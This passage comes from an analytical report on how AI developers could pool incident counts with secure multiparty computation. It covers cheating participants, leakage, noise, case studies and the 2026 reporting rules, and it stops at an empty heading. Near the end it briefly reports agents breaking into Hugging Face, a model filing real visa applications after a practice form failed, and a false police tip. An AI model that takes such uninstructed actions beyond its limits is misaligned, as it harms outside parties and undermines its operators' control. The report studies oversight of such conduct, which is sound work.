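The other reading is that the protocol adds no weakness that the statistic didn't already have, since the same lab could have forced a highest count of 50 with a trusted clerk or over a broadcast channel. Lies can also distort a statistic that nobody can force. No single lab can force a particular total, but B's lie cut the total from 49 to 19.

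The second reading is right about the protocol, but the first still matters when the labs choose what to compute. Only one output is suspect in the theorem's sense, and the others can be informative. If the protocol outputs a highest count of 30, then no honest lab had more than 30 incidents, although a cheater may have.

### How far one lie moves the result

The table shows what a single false entry does to three statistics when the cap is 50:

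| Entries of A, B and C | Highest | Median | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 30, 7 (true) | 30 | 12 | 49 |
| 12, 0, 7 (B lies) | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| 12, 30, 50 (C lies) | 50 | 30 | 92 |

A lie can raise the reported maximum to the cap. Only the lab with the highest count can lower the reported maximum by lying, and only to the second-highest count. A lie can change a total by at most the size of the permitted range, as *Differential Secrecy for Distributed Data* (2022) notes for sums of data that pass a size check.

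One lie can move the median only to a neighbouring count, but with three labs that count can be far away, as when C's lie moves the median from 12 to 30. If seven labs had 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 incidents, one lie could move the median only from 11 to 10 or 12, but it could change the total from 77 to anything from 63 to 119.

### Checking the entries

The simplest check is a range proof, which shows that a number lies between two limits without disclosing the number. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) uses such proofs in a system where one server adds up data from many clients. If the server follows the protocol and not too many clients cheat or drop out, cheaters can affect the sum only by misreporting within the permitted range. For the labs, this rules out entries like −18 or 5,000, but not B's zero. A lower cap would limit how much a lab can overstate its count, but would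 also stop a lab from reporting a real disaster in full.

Labs can go further by committing to their records. Each lab could publish a weekly hash of its incident log, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the log. At the end of the quarter, the lab would prove in zero knowledge that its entry equals the number of incidents in the log. B could then no longer delete 30 incidents because the quarter looked bad.

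The proof has to cover the number that enters the computation. Otherwise B could publish the hash of a genuine log and enter 0 anyway. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) makes this point about data that participants have committed to in advance. In that design, the program that loads the data hashes exactly the bytes it shares, because a hash declared by the machine's operator is not enough. The proof should also name the quarter, so that B cannot reuse an old proof. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), which combines commitments with range proofs, similarly binds all its proofs to their context.

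A commitment prevents a lab from changing an entry later, but the entry may be false. An outsider's signature is stronger evidence if the signer knows the facts. Many of Brânzei and colleagues' results assume that participants either enter the truth or stay out. They suggest that in practice this requires a trusted authority to sign the entries, or some way to detect false ones afterwards and punish the liar, in court or in later rounds. For example, a customer or researcher who reports an incident could keep a signed receipt and later check that the lab's log includes the incident, though this works only for incidents that outsiders notice.

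An audit can use the commitments, because a lab cannot show the auditor a different log from the one it committed to. Audits don't need to be frequent if the penalty is large. If an auditor checks one entry in ten and always detects a false one, a penalty of more than ten times the gain from lying makes the lie unprofitable on average. Legal penalties work only for lies that somebody can prove. The auditor has to see the log, so the labs must again trust an outsider, though only with the records of the lab under audit.

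**None of these checks covers an incident that a lab never logged.** Penalties for false entries may make this problem worse, because a lab can still lower its count without lying by monitoring its models less closely. The lab with the best monitoring may then report the most incidents and look the least safe.

Labs may also count differently. If 18 users report the same flaw, A may log one incident and B may log 18. Both logs are genuine and every proof is valid, but the sum means very little. The labs have to agree on how to count before the first run.

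The same problem arises in cybersecurity. In *Secure Multiparty Computation for Cooperative Cyber Risk Assessment*, Hogan, Luther and colleagues propose that organisations pool data on past attacks to decide which vulnerabilities to patch first. Their approach keeps each organisation's data private even if a limited number of the others collude. But the risk estimates would still be wrong if organisations left out embarrassing attacks or classified similar ones differently.

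### What the result gives away

If all three developers report honestly and the total is 49, A can subtract its own count and learn that B and C had 37 incidents between them. If A and B collude, they can work out C's exact count, just as they could if a trusted clerk had computed the total.

Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, measured this kind of leak for sums and averages. What matters is the number of bystanders, meaning participants who are neither colluding nor the target. If all figures are independent and follow the same normal distribution, a sum with *s* bystanders reveals ½ log₂((*s* + 1)/*s*) bits about the target. Losing one bit is like halving the number of equally likely possibilities. The formula gives the following values for small groups of labs:

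| Labs | Colluding labs | Bystanders | Bits revealed about the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Everything |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 0.16 |

Half a bit is not much information. In the example, A considers 51 values possible for B's count before the run (0 to 50) and 38 after it (0 to 37). Baccarini and colleagues recommend at least six participants outside the colluding group if a salary survey is to reduce the uncertainty about anyone's salary by no more than 5%. Six labs with one curious member fall just short, with five outside. The number needed depends on the data, and two or three bystanders can be enough when the entries are harder to guess.

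These are averages, and a single result can reveal far more. If the total is 0, everyone learns that every lab entered 0. Rivals also know things about each other that the formula doesn't account for. If A concludes from news reports that C had between 5 and 10 incidents, it can work out from the total that B had between 27 and 32.

Publishing the highest count also reveals an exact figure, B's 30. The result doesn't name B, but A and C can identify it by telling each other their own counts. Several statistics that look harmless separately can together reveal every count. If the three labs publish their total (49), median (12) and highest count (30), anyone can work out that the remaining count is 49 − 30 − 12 = 7. A then knows both rivals' counts, but not which rival has which.

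A participant can enter a false figure to spy on others as well as to mislead them. *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (2018) gives an example in which a participant that enters 2 learns little about another's figure, but one that enters 15 learns it exactly. Baccarini and colleagues prove that when the statistic is a total, a participant learns the same amount whatever it enters. But a false entry can reveal more when the statistic is the highest count. If A enters its true count of 12 and no rival's count is higher, that is all A learns. If it enters 0, it always learns its rivals' highest count.

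### Hiding each lab's count with noise

Labs that find the exact total too revealing can add random noise to it. Differential privacy is the standard way to define how much noise is enough. *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (Beimel, Nissim and Omri, 2011) distinguishes differential privacy, which addresses what to compute, from secure computation, which addresses how to compute it.

Let *x* and *x*′ be two lists of counts that differ in only one lab's entry. A randomised statistic *f* is *ε*-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set *V* of possible results,

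Pr[*f*(*x*) ∈ *V*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*f*(*x*′) ∈ *V*].

With *ε* = 1, changing one lab's count can therefore make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. Even someone who knows every other lab's count can't infer much about that lab from the result.

The usual method is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and has the density exp(−|*y*|/*λ*)/(2*λ*). The scale *λ* must be the most that one lab can change the statistic, divided by *ε*. With a cap of 50, one lab can change the total by up to 50, so for *ε* = 1 the scale is 50. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 50, or about 71 incidents, and exceeds 150 in either direction about 5% of the time.

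This makes the total useless. The true figure is 49, but the published one will fall between −101 and 199 in 95% of cases, which is a wider range than the 0 to 150 the labs already knew the total had to be in. To keep the error below 5 incidents 95% of the time, they would need *ε* = 30. One lab's count could then change the probability of a result by a factor of about ten trillion, which is no meaningful protection.

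The problem is that the noise has to hide one lab's whole contribution, and with three labs that contribution can be a large part of the total. The amount of noise does not depend on the number of participants, so its effect on the average shrinks as the group grows:

| Participants | Standard deviation of the noise in the average (cap 50, *ε* = 1) |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 23.6 |
| 6 | 11.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 |
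| 1,000,000 | 0.00007 |

This is why the method suits large populations. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a Google system that operates in a setting with millions of phones. It combines data from individual phones and reveals only a total with noise added. Three to six labs cannot get both privacy and accuracy this way. Switching to the median or the highest count doesn't help with this method, because in the worst case one lab can also move either by the full 50. With counts of 0, 0 and 50, for example, changing one 0 to 50 moves the median from 0 to 50.

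Labs could hide individual incidents instead of whole counts. One incident changes the total by 1, so with *ε* = 1 the noise would exceed 3 only 5% of the time. That might protect a customer involved in one incident, but it would not hide whether B had 30 incidents or none, because the factor *e* is multiplied once for each incident, giving *e*³⁰.

The labs also have to decide who draws the noise. If each lab adds its own, colluding labs can subtract theirs, so the noise from the remaining labs must be enough on its own. If two of three labs may collude, each has to add the full amount, which raises the standard deviation of the total from 71 to about 122. The labs can avoid this by drawing the noise jointly within the protocol, so that no lab knows any part of it.

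### Noise conflicts with guaranteed output

The domination theorem also covers statistics with random results, because Cohen and colleagues define the clerk's functions as random processes. A plain noisy total is not dominated, since no lab can force a particular number when the clerk adds noise. Three labs with one possible cheater therefore cannot guarantee a noisy total over private links.

The conflict goes beyond totals. Suppose a group of labs can force the output *y\** in a differentially private statistic. When they do so, every other output has probability 0. Changing one lab's entry can multiply that probability by at most *e*^*ε*, so it stays at 0. By changing the entries one at a time, we can reach every possible list of entries, and the output is always *y\**. A statistic that is differentially private for all entries can therefore be dominated only if it is constant, which makes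 it useless. (This is a derivation from the two definitions.)

If the labs add a "withdraw" entry, the noisy total becomes 1-dominated, so three of them can guarantee it. The noise protects the counts but not the decision to withdraw. If C is known to withdraw only after bad quarters, a missing total strongly suggests that C had one. With a broadcast channel, an honest majority can guarantee the noisy total without the "withdraw" entry.

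### Repeated totals and changes of membership

A total that reveals little by itself can reveal one lab's figure when compared with another total. Suppose a fourth lab, D, joins the group, and the labs recompute last quarter's total so that the series stays comparable. The total rises from 49 to 69, and every reader learns that D had 20 incidents. If instead C leaves and the other two recompute the old total without it, the drop from 49 to 42 reveals C's 7 incidents, even if C did nothing wrong and took no part in the second run. Baccarini and colleagues show that a participant that leaves loses all its privacy if everyone else repeats the computation with the same figures.

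Corrections have the same effect. If B admits that its zero was false and the labs run the protocol again, the total rises from 19 to 49, so everyone learns that B had 30 incidents. A lab therefore can't correct a lie without revealing its true count, unless other labs revise their entries in the same run.

For repeated runs on the same data, Baccarini and colleagues recommend replacing about half of the bystanders. The second run then reveals about 30% as much additional information as the first. When six of ten bystanders stay for the second run, a participant that took part only in the first loses an additional 52%. Surveys with many contributors can plan for this, but a group of three to six labs cannot replace half its members. A simpler rule for such a group is to publish only one total for each quarter and include new members only from the next quarter on.

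New counts each quarter make the subtraction less exact, but they may not hide the count of a lab that leaves. Suppose the total falls from 49 to 43 in the first quarter without C. If readers know that the combined count of A and B rarely changes by more than 5 between quarters, they can infer that C probably had between 1 and 11 incidents in its last quarter.

Adding noise cannot solve this without making the totals much less accurate, because the privacy losses add up. Eight quarterly totals with *ε* = 1 each give *ε* = 8 for a lab's whole series of counts, which allows a factor of almost 3,000. To keep the sum at 1 over two years, the labs would have to make each quarter's noise eight times as large, with a standard deviation of about 566 incidents on a total that cannot exceed 150.

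## What have organisations that pooled confidential figures relied on?

Companies and public bodies have used secure multiparty computation to pool data on wages, auction bids and losses from cyberattacks. The participants mostly trusted one server, or a small group of servers, to follow the protocol, and a university, a trade body or a city government brought them together. None of the projects described here is known to have guaranteed a result against active cheaters over private links alone.

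The closest match to labs adding up their incidents is SCRAM, a platform from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that organisations use to add up cyberattacks and what they cost (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, *SCRAM*, 2020). One of its designers, Andrew Lo, had earlier co-written *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011), which proposed that banks compute joint figures on their risks without a trusted third party.

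Before SCRAM, companies could pool such data only through a trusted third party, according to researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*. Many refused because the third party could lose the data in a breach or disclose it by accident.

### Adding up encrypted forms

SCRAM uses homomorphic encryption, which makes it possible to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Its inventors, Weitzner, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Party Computation System*, a patent application, describe roughly these steps:

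1. Each company generates a private key and a matching public key. A central server combines the public keys into one shared key and sends it to everyone.
2. Each company fills in a form. Its own computer checks the form for missing entries, text in place of numbers and values outside the permitted range, then encrypts it with the shared key and sends it to the server.
3. The server adds up the encrypted forms and sends the companies the encrypted total.
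4. Each company partly decrypts the total with its private key. The server combines these partial decryptions and sends everyone the result.

The SCRAM team told Help Net Security that nobody can unlock the data without the keys of all participants. The server therefore cannot decrypt a company's form, even with the help of all the other companies. But those companies could work out that company's figures by pooling their own and subtracting them from the published totals.

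The design protects much less against active cheating. (The rest of this paragraph is a derivation from the four steps.) Any company can block the result by refusing to decrypt, but it has to decide before it sees the total, because the partial decryptions go only to the server. The server sees the total first and could withhold it. It could also tell one company that the total is 49 and another that it is 60, so the companies rely on it in place of a broadcast channel. They also rely on it for privacy, since a dishonest server could send out one company's encrypted form as if it were the total. To rule this out, the companies have to see all the encrypted forms and redo the addition themselves.

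The patent application also covers a version in which only some of the participants hold keys. Fewer companies can then block the run, but if all the keyholders collude with the server, they can read everybody's figures. Labs face the same tradeoff when they choose how many shares are needed to recover a number in Shamir's scheme.

The checks in the second step run on the company's own computer and catch honest mistakes, not lies.

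### What the companies learned

Help Net Security reported that the researchers recruited seven large companies for the first run, while *Mind the Gap* (Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues) gives the number as six. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (Trocoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues, 2022) mentions that one company had entered its data in the wrong format, which may explain the difference.

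The companies pooled about 50 incidents and compared them with a standard list of nearly 200 security measures, Security Magazine reported. Three weaknesses had each cost them more than $1 million in total, according to MIT's *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. All the companies said they blocked unauthorised ports (the numbered entry points computers use to communicate), yet attacks through such ports had caused high losses. A survey of defences alone would have been unlikely to reveal this.

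Many other companies were interested but wanted to see the first results before contributing their data. If every lab waits for results, there will be none, so one has to contribute first or the group has to start with a less sensitive figure.

SCRAM has since handled larger groups. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024), a set of lecture slides, presents data from 84 municipalities. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated their backups at 84 but their preparations for responding to an incident at 21. The average municipality had 0.016 incidents a year, or about one every 60 years, at an average cost of $157,688.

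### Four incidents among 25 companies

Reynolds and colleagues used SCRAM with 25 American companies that had combined revenues of over $23 billion. The companies belonged to the same industry body for sharing security information. Each company rated itself on 22 security measures and reported its incidents with losses above $5,000 between January 2021 and June 2023. For each incident, it also named up to five measures that had failed.

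There were only four incidents, with total losses of $580,000. That is 0.064 incidents per company per year and $145,000 per incident, so the average company could expect to lose $9,280 a year.

The researchers also estimated how much more a company with weak security loses. They could not see any company's figures, so they assumed that the largest losses went with the weakest security and fitted a curve through three points. One point was the average, and the other two were guesses at individual losses, placed at 30% below and 15% above average security. The curve may be roughly right, but the data cannot confirm that weak security had anything to do with the losses.

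The companies could have tested this with sums alone (a derivation). Each would have entered its security score, its loss, the square of each, and the score multiplied by the loss. The five totals are enough to compute the correlation between security and losses. An estimate from four incidents would have been very uncertain, and publishing more totals reveals more about each company. Participants also have to think of such questions before the run, because nobody can go back to the individual records afterwards. Reynolds and colleagues note that they cannot clean the data either.

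Even these few totals were enough to estimate one company's loss. Companies had also reported which of five bands their losses fell into, and the result showed two companies between $50,000 and $500,000 and a third between $5,000 and $50,000. By subtracting from the $580,000, the researchers put the largest loss at about $450,000.

A participant could infer more. If the bands show each company's total loss, a company in the upper band that had lost $100,000 would know that the other one had lost between $430,000 and $475,000 (our calculation from the published figures). It would not know which of the other 24 companies that was, but with three to six labs there would be far fewer candidates.

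Magrefty studied this problem systematically in *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis, by setting up SCRAM's totals as constraints in a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. This showed that the totals reveal sensitive information about individual participants. Existing remedies did not work well with so few participants, so Magrefty proposed two others. One turns each number into yes-or-no questions that participants sometimes answer at random. The other groups similar figures and publishes only a summary of each group. The second remedy would not help much with three labs, because a group may contain only one of them.

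### Agreeing on what to count

Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues criticise SCRAM for depending on a central party, requiring people to type figures into computers disconnected from any network, and handling only counts and sums. In their system, organisations keep records of attacks in a widely used program called MISP and choose the name of each piece of malware from a common list. The software can then count attacks of each type across all the organisations without anyone retyping or reformatting the data.

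AI developers could use a similar list of incident types to make their counts comparable.

The system combines homomorphic encryption with multiparty computation, and it can also train a model on the pooled records, for example to recognise attempts to overwhelm a website with traffic. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues chose this combination partly because ordinary multiparty protocols send so much data that they usually work for only three or four parties. The volume of data matters much less when adding up a few counts than when training a model.

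### Leaving the work to a few servers

Most of these projects separate the organisations that supply figures from the computers that process them. In Denmark in 2008, farmers traded contracts to grow sugar beet in an auction, and three servers computed the price. One server belonged to the company that bought the beet, one to the growers' association and one to the researchers. An association of Estonian technology companies later used three servers to compare its members' financial figures. In both cases no single server could read the data, but the participants relied on all three to follow the protocol.

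*SEPIA* (2009) describes a larger-scale system for computing statistics about network traffic and attacks, and reports that nine computers could process data from 140 organisations almost in real time. It leaves handling crashed computers and active cheaters to future work. *Reduce to the Max* (2011), which presents a method for adding up data such as incident records, explicitly assumes that nobody interrupts the run or enters false data.

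If the labs used separate servers, the restrictions in the earlier sections would depend on how many servers cheat, not how many labs do. Suppose the labs split their counts among four servers run by independent organisations, at most one of which cheats. Fewer than a third of the servers are then dishonest, so they can compute any function, including the exact total, with full security over private links. Each lab accepts the result that at least three servers report. This works even if most of the labs cheat, since a lab can only choose its own count. (This is a derivation from the one-third result.) With three servers, as in Denmark and Estonia, one cheating server would bring back the restrictions.

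Some recent designs protect against cheating as well as curiosity. *Efficient Protocols for Binary Fields in the 3-Party Honest Majority MPC Setting* (Savage and Thomson, 2024), a draft internet standard by engineers at Meta and Mozilla, describes a three-party protocol that detects a single cheater with high probability. *Senate* (2020), a research platform for joint data analysis, is also secure against active cheaters. Detecting cheating keeps participants from accepting a false result, but doesn't by itself ensure that they get the correct one.

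### From a pledge to a law

The best-documented long-running case is in Boston, where employers promised the mayor they would help measure pay gaps between men and women. Their lawyers then refused to let payroll data leave the companies, according to Boston University's *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*. A team at the university built a first prototype within nine months. Employers encrypt their data in a web browser and upload it to a cloud service.

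The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the city and employers, runs a survey on pay equity in Boston every two years. Boston University's *Multi-Party Computation Software to Evaluate Pay Equity in the City of Boston* reports that more than 60 companies took part, including the defence company Raytheon and the bank State Street. The university provides the software and the council gets only aggregate figures, according to the council's *Ensuring Secure and Private Data Analysis*.

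The figures have been useful for tracking the gender pay gap. By 2023 it had shrunk by 30%, according to Boston University's *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023). But it was still 30 cents on the dollar once performance pay was included, because men received more than three times as much of it on average, a difference that a survey of base salaries would have missed.

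The employers rely on the university and the council to do their jobs properly. Neither competes with the employers, and both would lose the project if they misused the data. An employer also has little reason to sabotage a run, since it could decline to sign the pledge. Letting employers opt out weakens the survey, though, because those with large pay gaps may be the least willing to join.

A law can deal with this better than a protocol. In May 2025, Massachusetts published its first statewide workforce report, as required by the Frances Perkins Workplace Equity Act. The report uses a platform that grew out of the Boston project, according to Boston University's *From Data to Policy* (2025). Employers must now submit data, but encryption lets them do so without making their own figures public. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track* adds that researchers and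 officials can query the data only for aggregates. Repeated queries make individual employers harder to protect, for the same reason that repeated totals can expose a lab.

### Using a chip as the clerk

Labs could also try to build the trusted clerk in hardware. A secure enclave is a protected area in a processor where a program runs in isolation, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read the program's data or change what it does. The chip can also sign a statement of which program the enclave is running, which lets people elsewhere check that it is the one they agreed on. This is called attestation.

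OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2024. They wanted to find out whether the institute could test a model without seeing the model or showing Anthropic the test questions. The trial used no secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that it used GPT-2, an old open model, in place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions.

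A researcher first wrote the test program using made-up versions of the model and the questions. Both organisations then read and approved the program. After that, the enclave, which ran on a rented Microsoft server with an NVIDIA chip, received the model and the questions over encrypted links. Only the researcher who had started the test got the result.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on a call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the data, run the test and return the result. But Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, put the run at "under two hours". The test was tiny on either figure, and Beers and Toner expect the largest models to require significant engineering work. The trial also left the model's design visible, and Trask and colleagues warn that large clusters of chips could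 leak information through the timing of their messages.

Incident counts would be a much easier job for an enclave, since they involve hardly any data and no model. An enclave that signs only one total per quarter could not tell A that the total is 49 and B that it is 60, so the labs would not need a broadcast channel to agree on the number. But whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off. A lab that hosts it could also let its own copy of the result through and hold back the others, so even fairness depends on the host. (These points are derivations.)

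The labs would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues rejected enclaves for this reason and because researchers keep finding vulnerabilities in them, which are harder to fix than flaws in software. They add that sending all the data to one place may be impractical when the organisations are in different countries. A flaw in an enclave can expose every lab's count, whereas with secret sharing an attacker has to break into several organisations.

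### Months of paperwork

In the OpenMined trial, people spent far more time agreeing on the computation than the computer spent running it. The same was true, on a much larger scale, of a US government pilot in 2025 and 2026 that prepared joint statistics from several organisations' data. *Secure Multiparty Computation*, from America's DataHub, describes the pilot's lessons.

The pilot used only synthetic data, which imitates the statistical properties of real records without describing real people. The team expected quick access to a JPMorgan Chase dataset because the bank lists it publicly. But the terms of use did not allow the team to share the data with the other agencies in the project, and the bank's data governance staff declined to clarify the terms. After about three months, the team still had no approval. The team recommends allowing four to six months for commercial data of this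 kind.

In January the team did get a synthetic dataset from a large American bank, after somebody inside the bank had argued the team's case, but the data lacked variables the study needed. Lawyers also advised that the organisations could not write and approve a new kind of agreement for privacy technology within 10 or 11 months.

Cryptography sometimes leaves less legal work. According to Beers and Toner, the video platform Dailymotion could skip an extensive legal review when outside researchers studied its recommendations without seeing its data. But Dailymotion had to decide only about its own data, and it could refuse any question. Several labs would each have to approve the same computation, and each might want different terms.

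Some obstacles had little to do with law or security. One hospital preferred a simpler method, matching records by scrambled identifiers, because it had seen that method used in a citywide study. Private companies seemed to need a business reason before they would involve their lawyers. The US Department of Veterans Affairs was easier to persuade after the team wrote a one-page summary explaining, in the department's own terms, how veterans would benefit.

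America's DataHub also expects that organisations which insist on multiparty computation will often refuse to release the exact results, and may want noise added to the published figures as well. Noise would ruin a total for three to six labs, so the labs would have to decide before the first run whether they can accept an exact total.

The software was less of a problem. The team used existing tools for most of its calculations and wrote its own code for linear regression, which those tools did not handle well. AI tools saved a lot of time by drafting some of the cryptographic code, but the team's cryptographers had to correct it.

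## Do these results fit the AI developers of 2026?

The leading AI developers already share some safety information with each other and with governments, mostly about particular threats or incidents. None of the arrangements described here is known to produce joint statistics, with or without cryptography.

### What developers share now

The main channel between companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members agreed in March 2025 to share information about model weaknesses, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). They have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards),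 according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Recipients may use what they learn only for nine listed safety purposes, which include improving evaluations but not publishing figures on the industry's safety record.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also cooperating more closely. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief said the three had been discussing safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported that they hope to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027. It would be modeled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The new authority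 would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undecided in late September.

Developers report to governments through several separate channels:

| Authority | What developers report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California (S.B. 53) | Incidents above a legal threshold | Depends on severity |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
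| European Union | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| US federal government | Incidents involving a developer's models, including breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | "Immediately", according to a White House task force |

The state deadlines come from CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The European deadlines come from the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025), which describes the EU's code of practice. The code also asks for a root-cause analysis and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It is formally voluntary, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* calls the code and the European Commission's guidelines the most authoritative reading of the law short of a court ruling.

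The federal channel is the newest. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the task force announced its demand in October 2026, shortly before three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. These practices also create channels for reporting near misses to the agencies. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, writes that a bill with reporting requirements had not reached the House floor by mid-September.

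In October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot to connect such efforts across borders. Interested countries would agree on common incident categories and exchange information securely, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

### What the reports leave out

In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Californian officials said this did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with each other.

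GovAI recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations, better records and follow-up to make sure developers fix what failed.

A joint count could show officials how much their thresholds miss. Suppose the labs reported three serious incidents in a quarter, and a joint computation showed that they also had 200 near misses. Officials would learn that most of the evidence lay below the threshold, without learning which labs held it. They would still have to do all the investigating themselves, because a total doesn't show what caused the incidents.

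The closest thing to a proposal of this kind is in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. They ranked incident sharing as their second most important priority. The agenda calls for privacy-preserving ways to share incidents and names anonymisation, aggregation and access control. Multiparty computation is one way to aggregate, but neither the agenda nor the Forum's brief mentions it in this context. The case for using it here is therefore an inference from the cryptography.

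### Which figures need secrecy?

The table lists some statistics that labs might want to compute. The ranges are illustrative.

| Statistic | Each lab's entry | Who could find it out without cryptography? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious containment failures in a quarter | 0 to 50 | An authority that receives every report |
| Near misses in a quarter | 0 to 1,000 | Nobody |
| Has any lab seen a given failure? | Yes or no | Forum members, if the lab tells them |
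| Average share of research tasks that agents finish unaided | 0 to 100% | Nobody, unless every lab publishes its share |
| Highest score on an agreed test, released models | 0 to 100% | Anyone who can run the test |
| Highest score on an agreed test, unreleased models | 0 to 100% | Nobody |

The test scores of released models need no protection, because outsiders can test the models themselves. Reports of serious containment failures need little protection from an authority that already has them. That authority could add them up and publish the total, although no single authority in the first table is sure to receive every report.

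Labs have the strongest reasons to keep near misses and the scores of unreleased models secret. No lab wants to be the only one to publish its near misses, and a score for an unreleased model shows rivals how far ahead or behind a lab is. The share of research tasks that agents complete unaided is just as sensitive, since it indicates how much of its own research a lab has automated. To combine their figures for that share, labs would also have to use the same tasks and agree on what "unaided" means.

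The labs may not need the average. A government worried about automated research might only want to know whether any lab has passed 80%, and labs can guarantee that kind of alarm in every setting in the earlier tables.

A lab that asks whether others have had a given failure must describe it, which reveals that the lab has probably had the failure itself. The labs could avoid this by agreeing on a list of failures in advance and answering for every item each quarter. A "yes" would still not help anyone fix the failure unless the lab concerned came forward, and the Forum already has a channel for that.

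### What counts as one incident, and when?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The federal practices of October 2026 offer one for containment failures. Under these practices, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if no one outside the company is affected. Incidents caused primarily by an attacker's instructions do not count. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

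Labs could still count differently under this definition. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice version of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. One lab might log this as one incident, another as two because it happened in two months, and a third as 20.

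The timing also matters. In July another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, but the company detected it only in late September and informed the police in early October. If labs assign incidents to the quarter in which they happened, they will often have to reopen old totals, and the change in a total can expose the lab that made the correction. They can avoid this by counting each incident in the quarter in which they detect it. (This rule is a derivation from the earlier results on repeated totals.)

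### Six companies may be only three participants

The thresholds in the theorems assume that the labs know how many of them might act together. That number is hard to judge in this industry. Amazon and Google invested early in Anthropic, and Microsoft invested early in OpenAI. Microsoft has since invested in Anthropic too. Anthropic and OpenAI also rent computing power from their investors.

An investment doesn't turn two companies into one cheater. A minority investor does not normally get to see a company's incident log or secret keys, and Google competes directly with Anthropic. But a cautious group might still ask what would happen if linked companies colluded. If we group each lab with its early investors, the six members of the Forum form three blocks:

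- Anthropic, Amazon and Google DeepMind
- OpenAI and Microsoft
- Meta

If the first block cheated, half of the participants would be cheating, and a protocol designed around a limit on the number of cheaters could no longer compute the total fairly. Counting blocks instead of participants gives a better result. In 1997, Hirt and Maurer replaced the limit *t* with a list of coalitions that might cheat. Without a broadcast channel, participants can compute every function with full security only if no three coalitions on the list together include everyone. With a broadcast channel, it is enough that no two coalitions together include everyone.

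The three blocks include all six companies, but any two of them leave at least one company out. This remains true if the labs count Microsoft in both of the first two blocks because it has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. So the six companies are in the same position as three labs with one cheater. They can guarantee their exact total with a broadcast channel but not without one. (The application to these companies is a derivation, and none of it is evidence that any of them would cheat.)

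Adding a fourth lab removes the hard case only if that lab is independent of the other three. If the three recruit one of their own investors, they may gain nothing.

Shared cloud suppliers are easier to deal with. A supplier that hosts a lab's protocol software could read the lab's shares or switch the software off. But adding up a few counts takes so little computing power that every lab can run the protocol on a computer in its own office.

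An intruder who broke into three of the six companies would also count as three coordinated cheaters, even if all six companies wanted to cooperate. Gekker and colleagues estimate that labs need at least five years and government support to withstand the best-funded state attackers. Using a separate computer that holds only the quarterly figures would reduce this risk too.

### Is a majority honest if every lab wants a low count?

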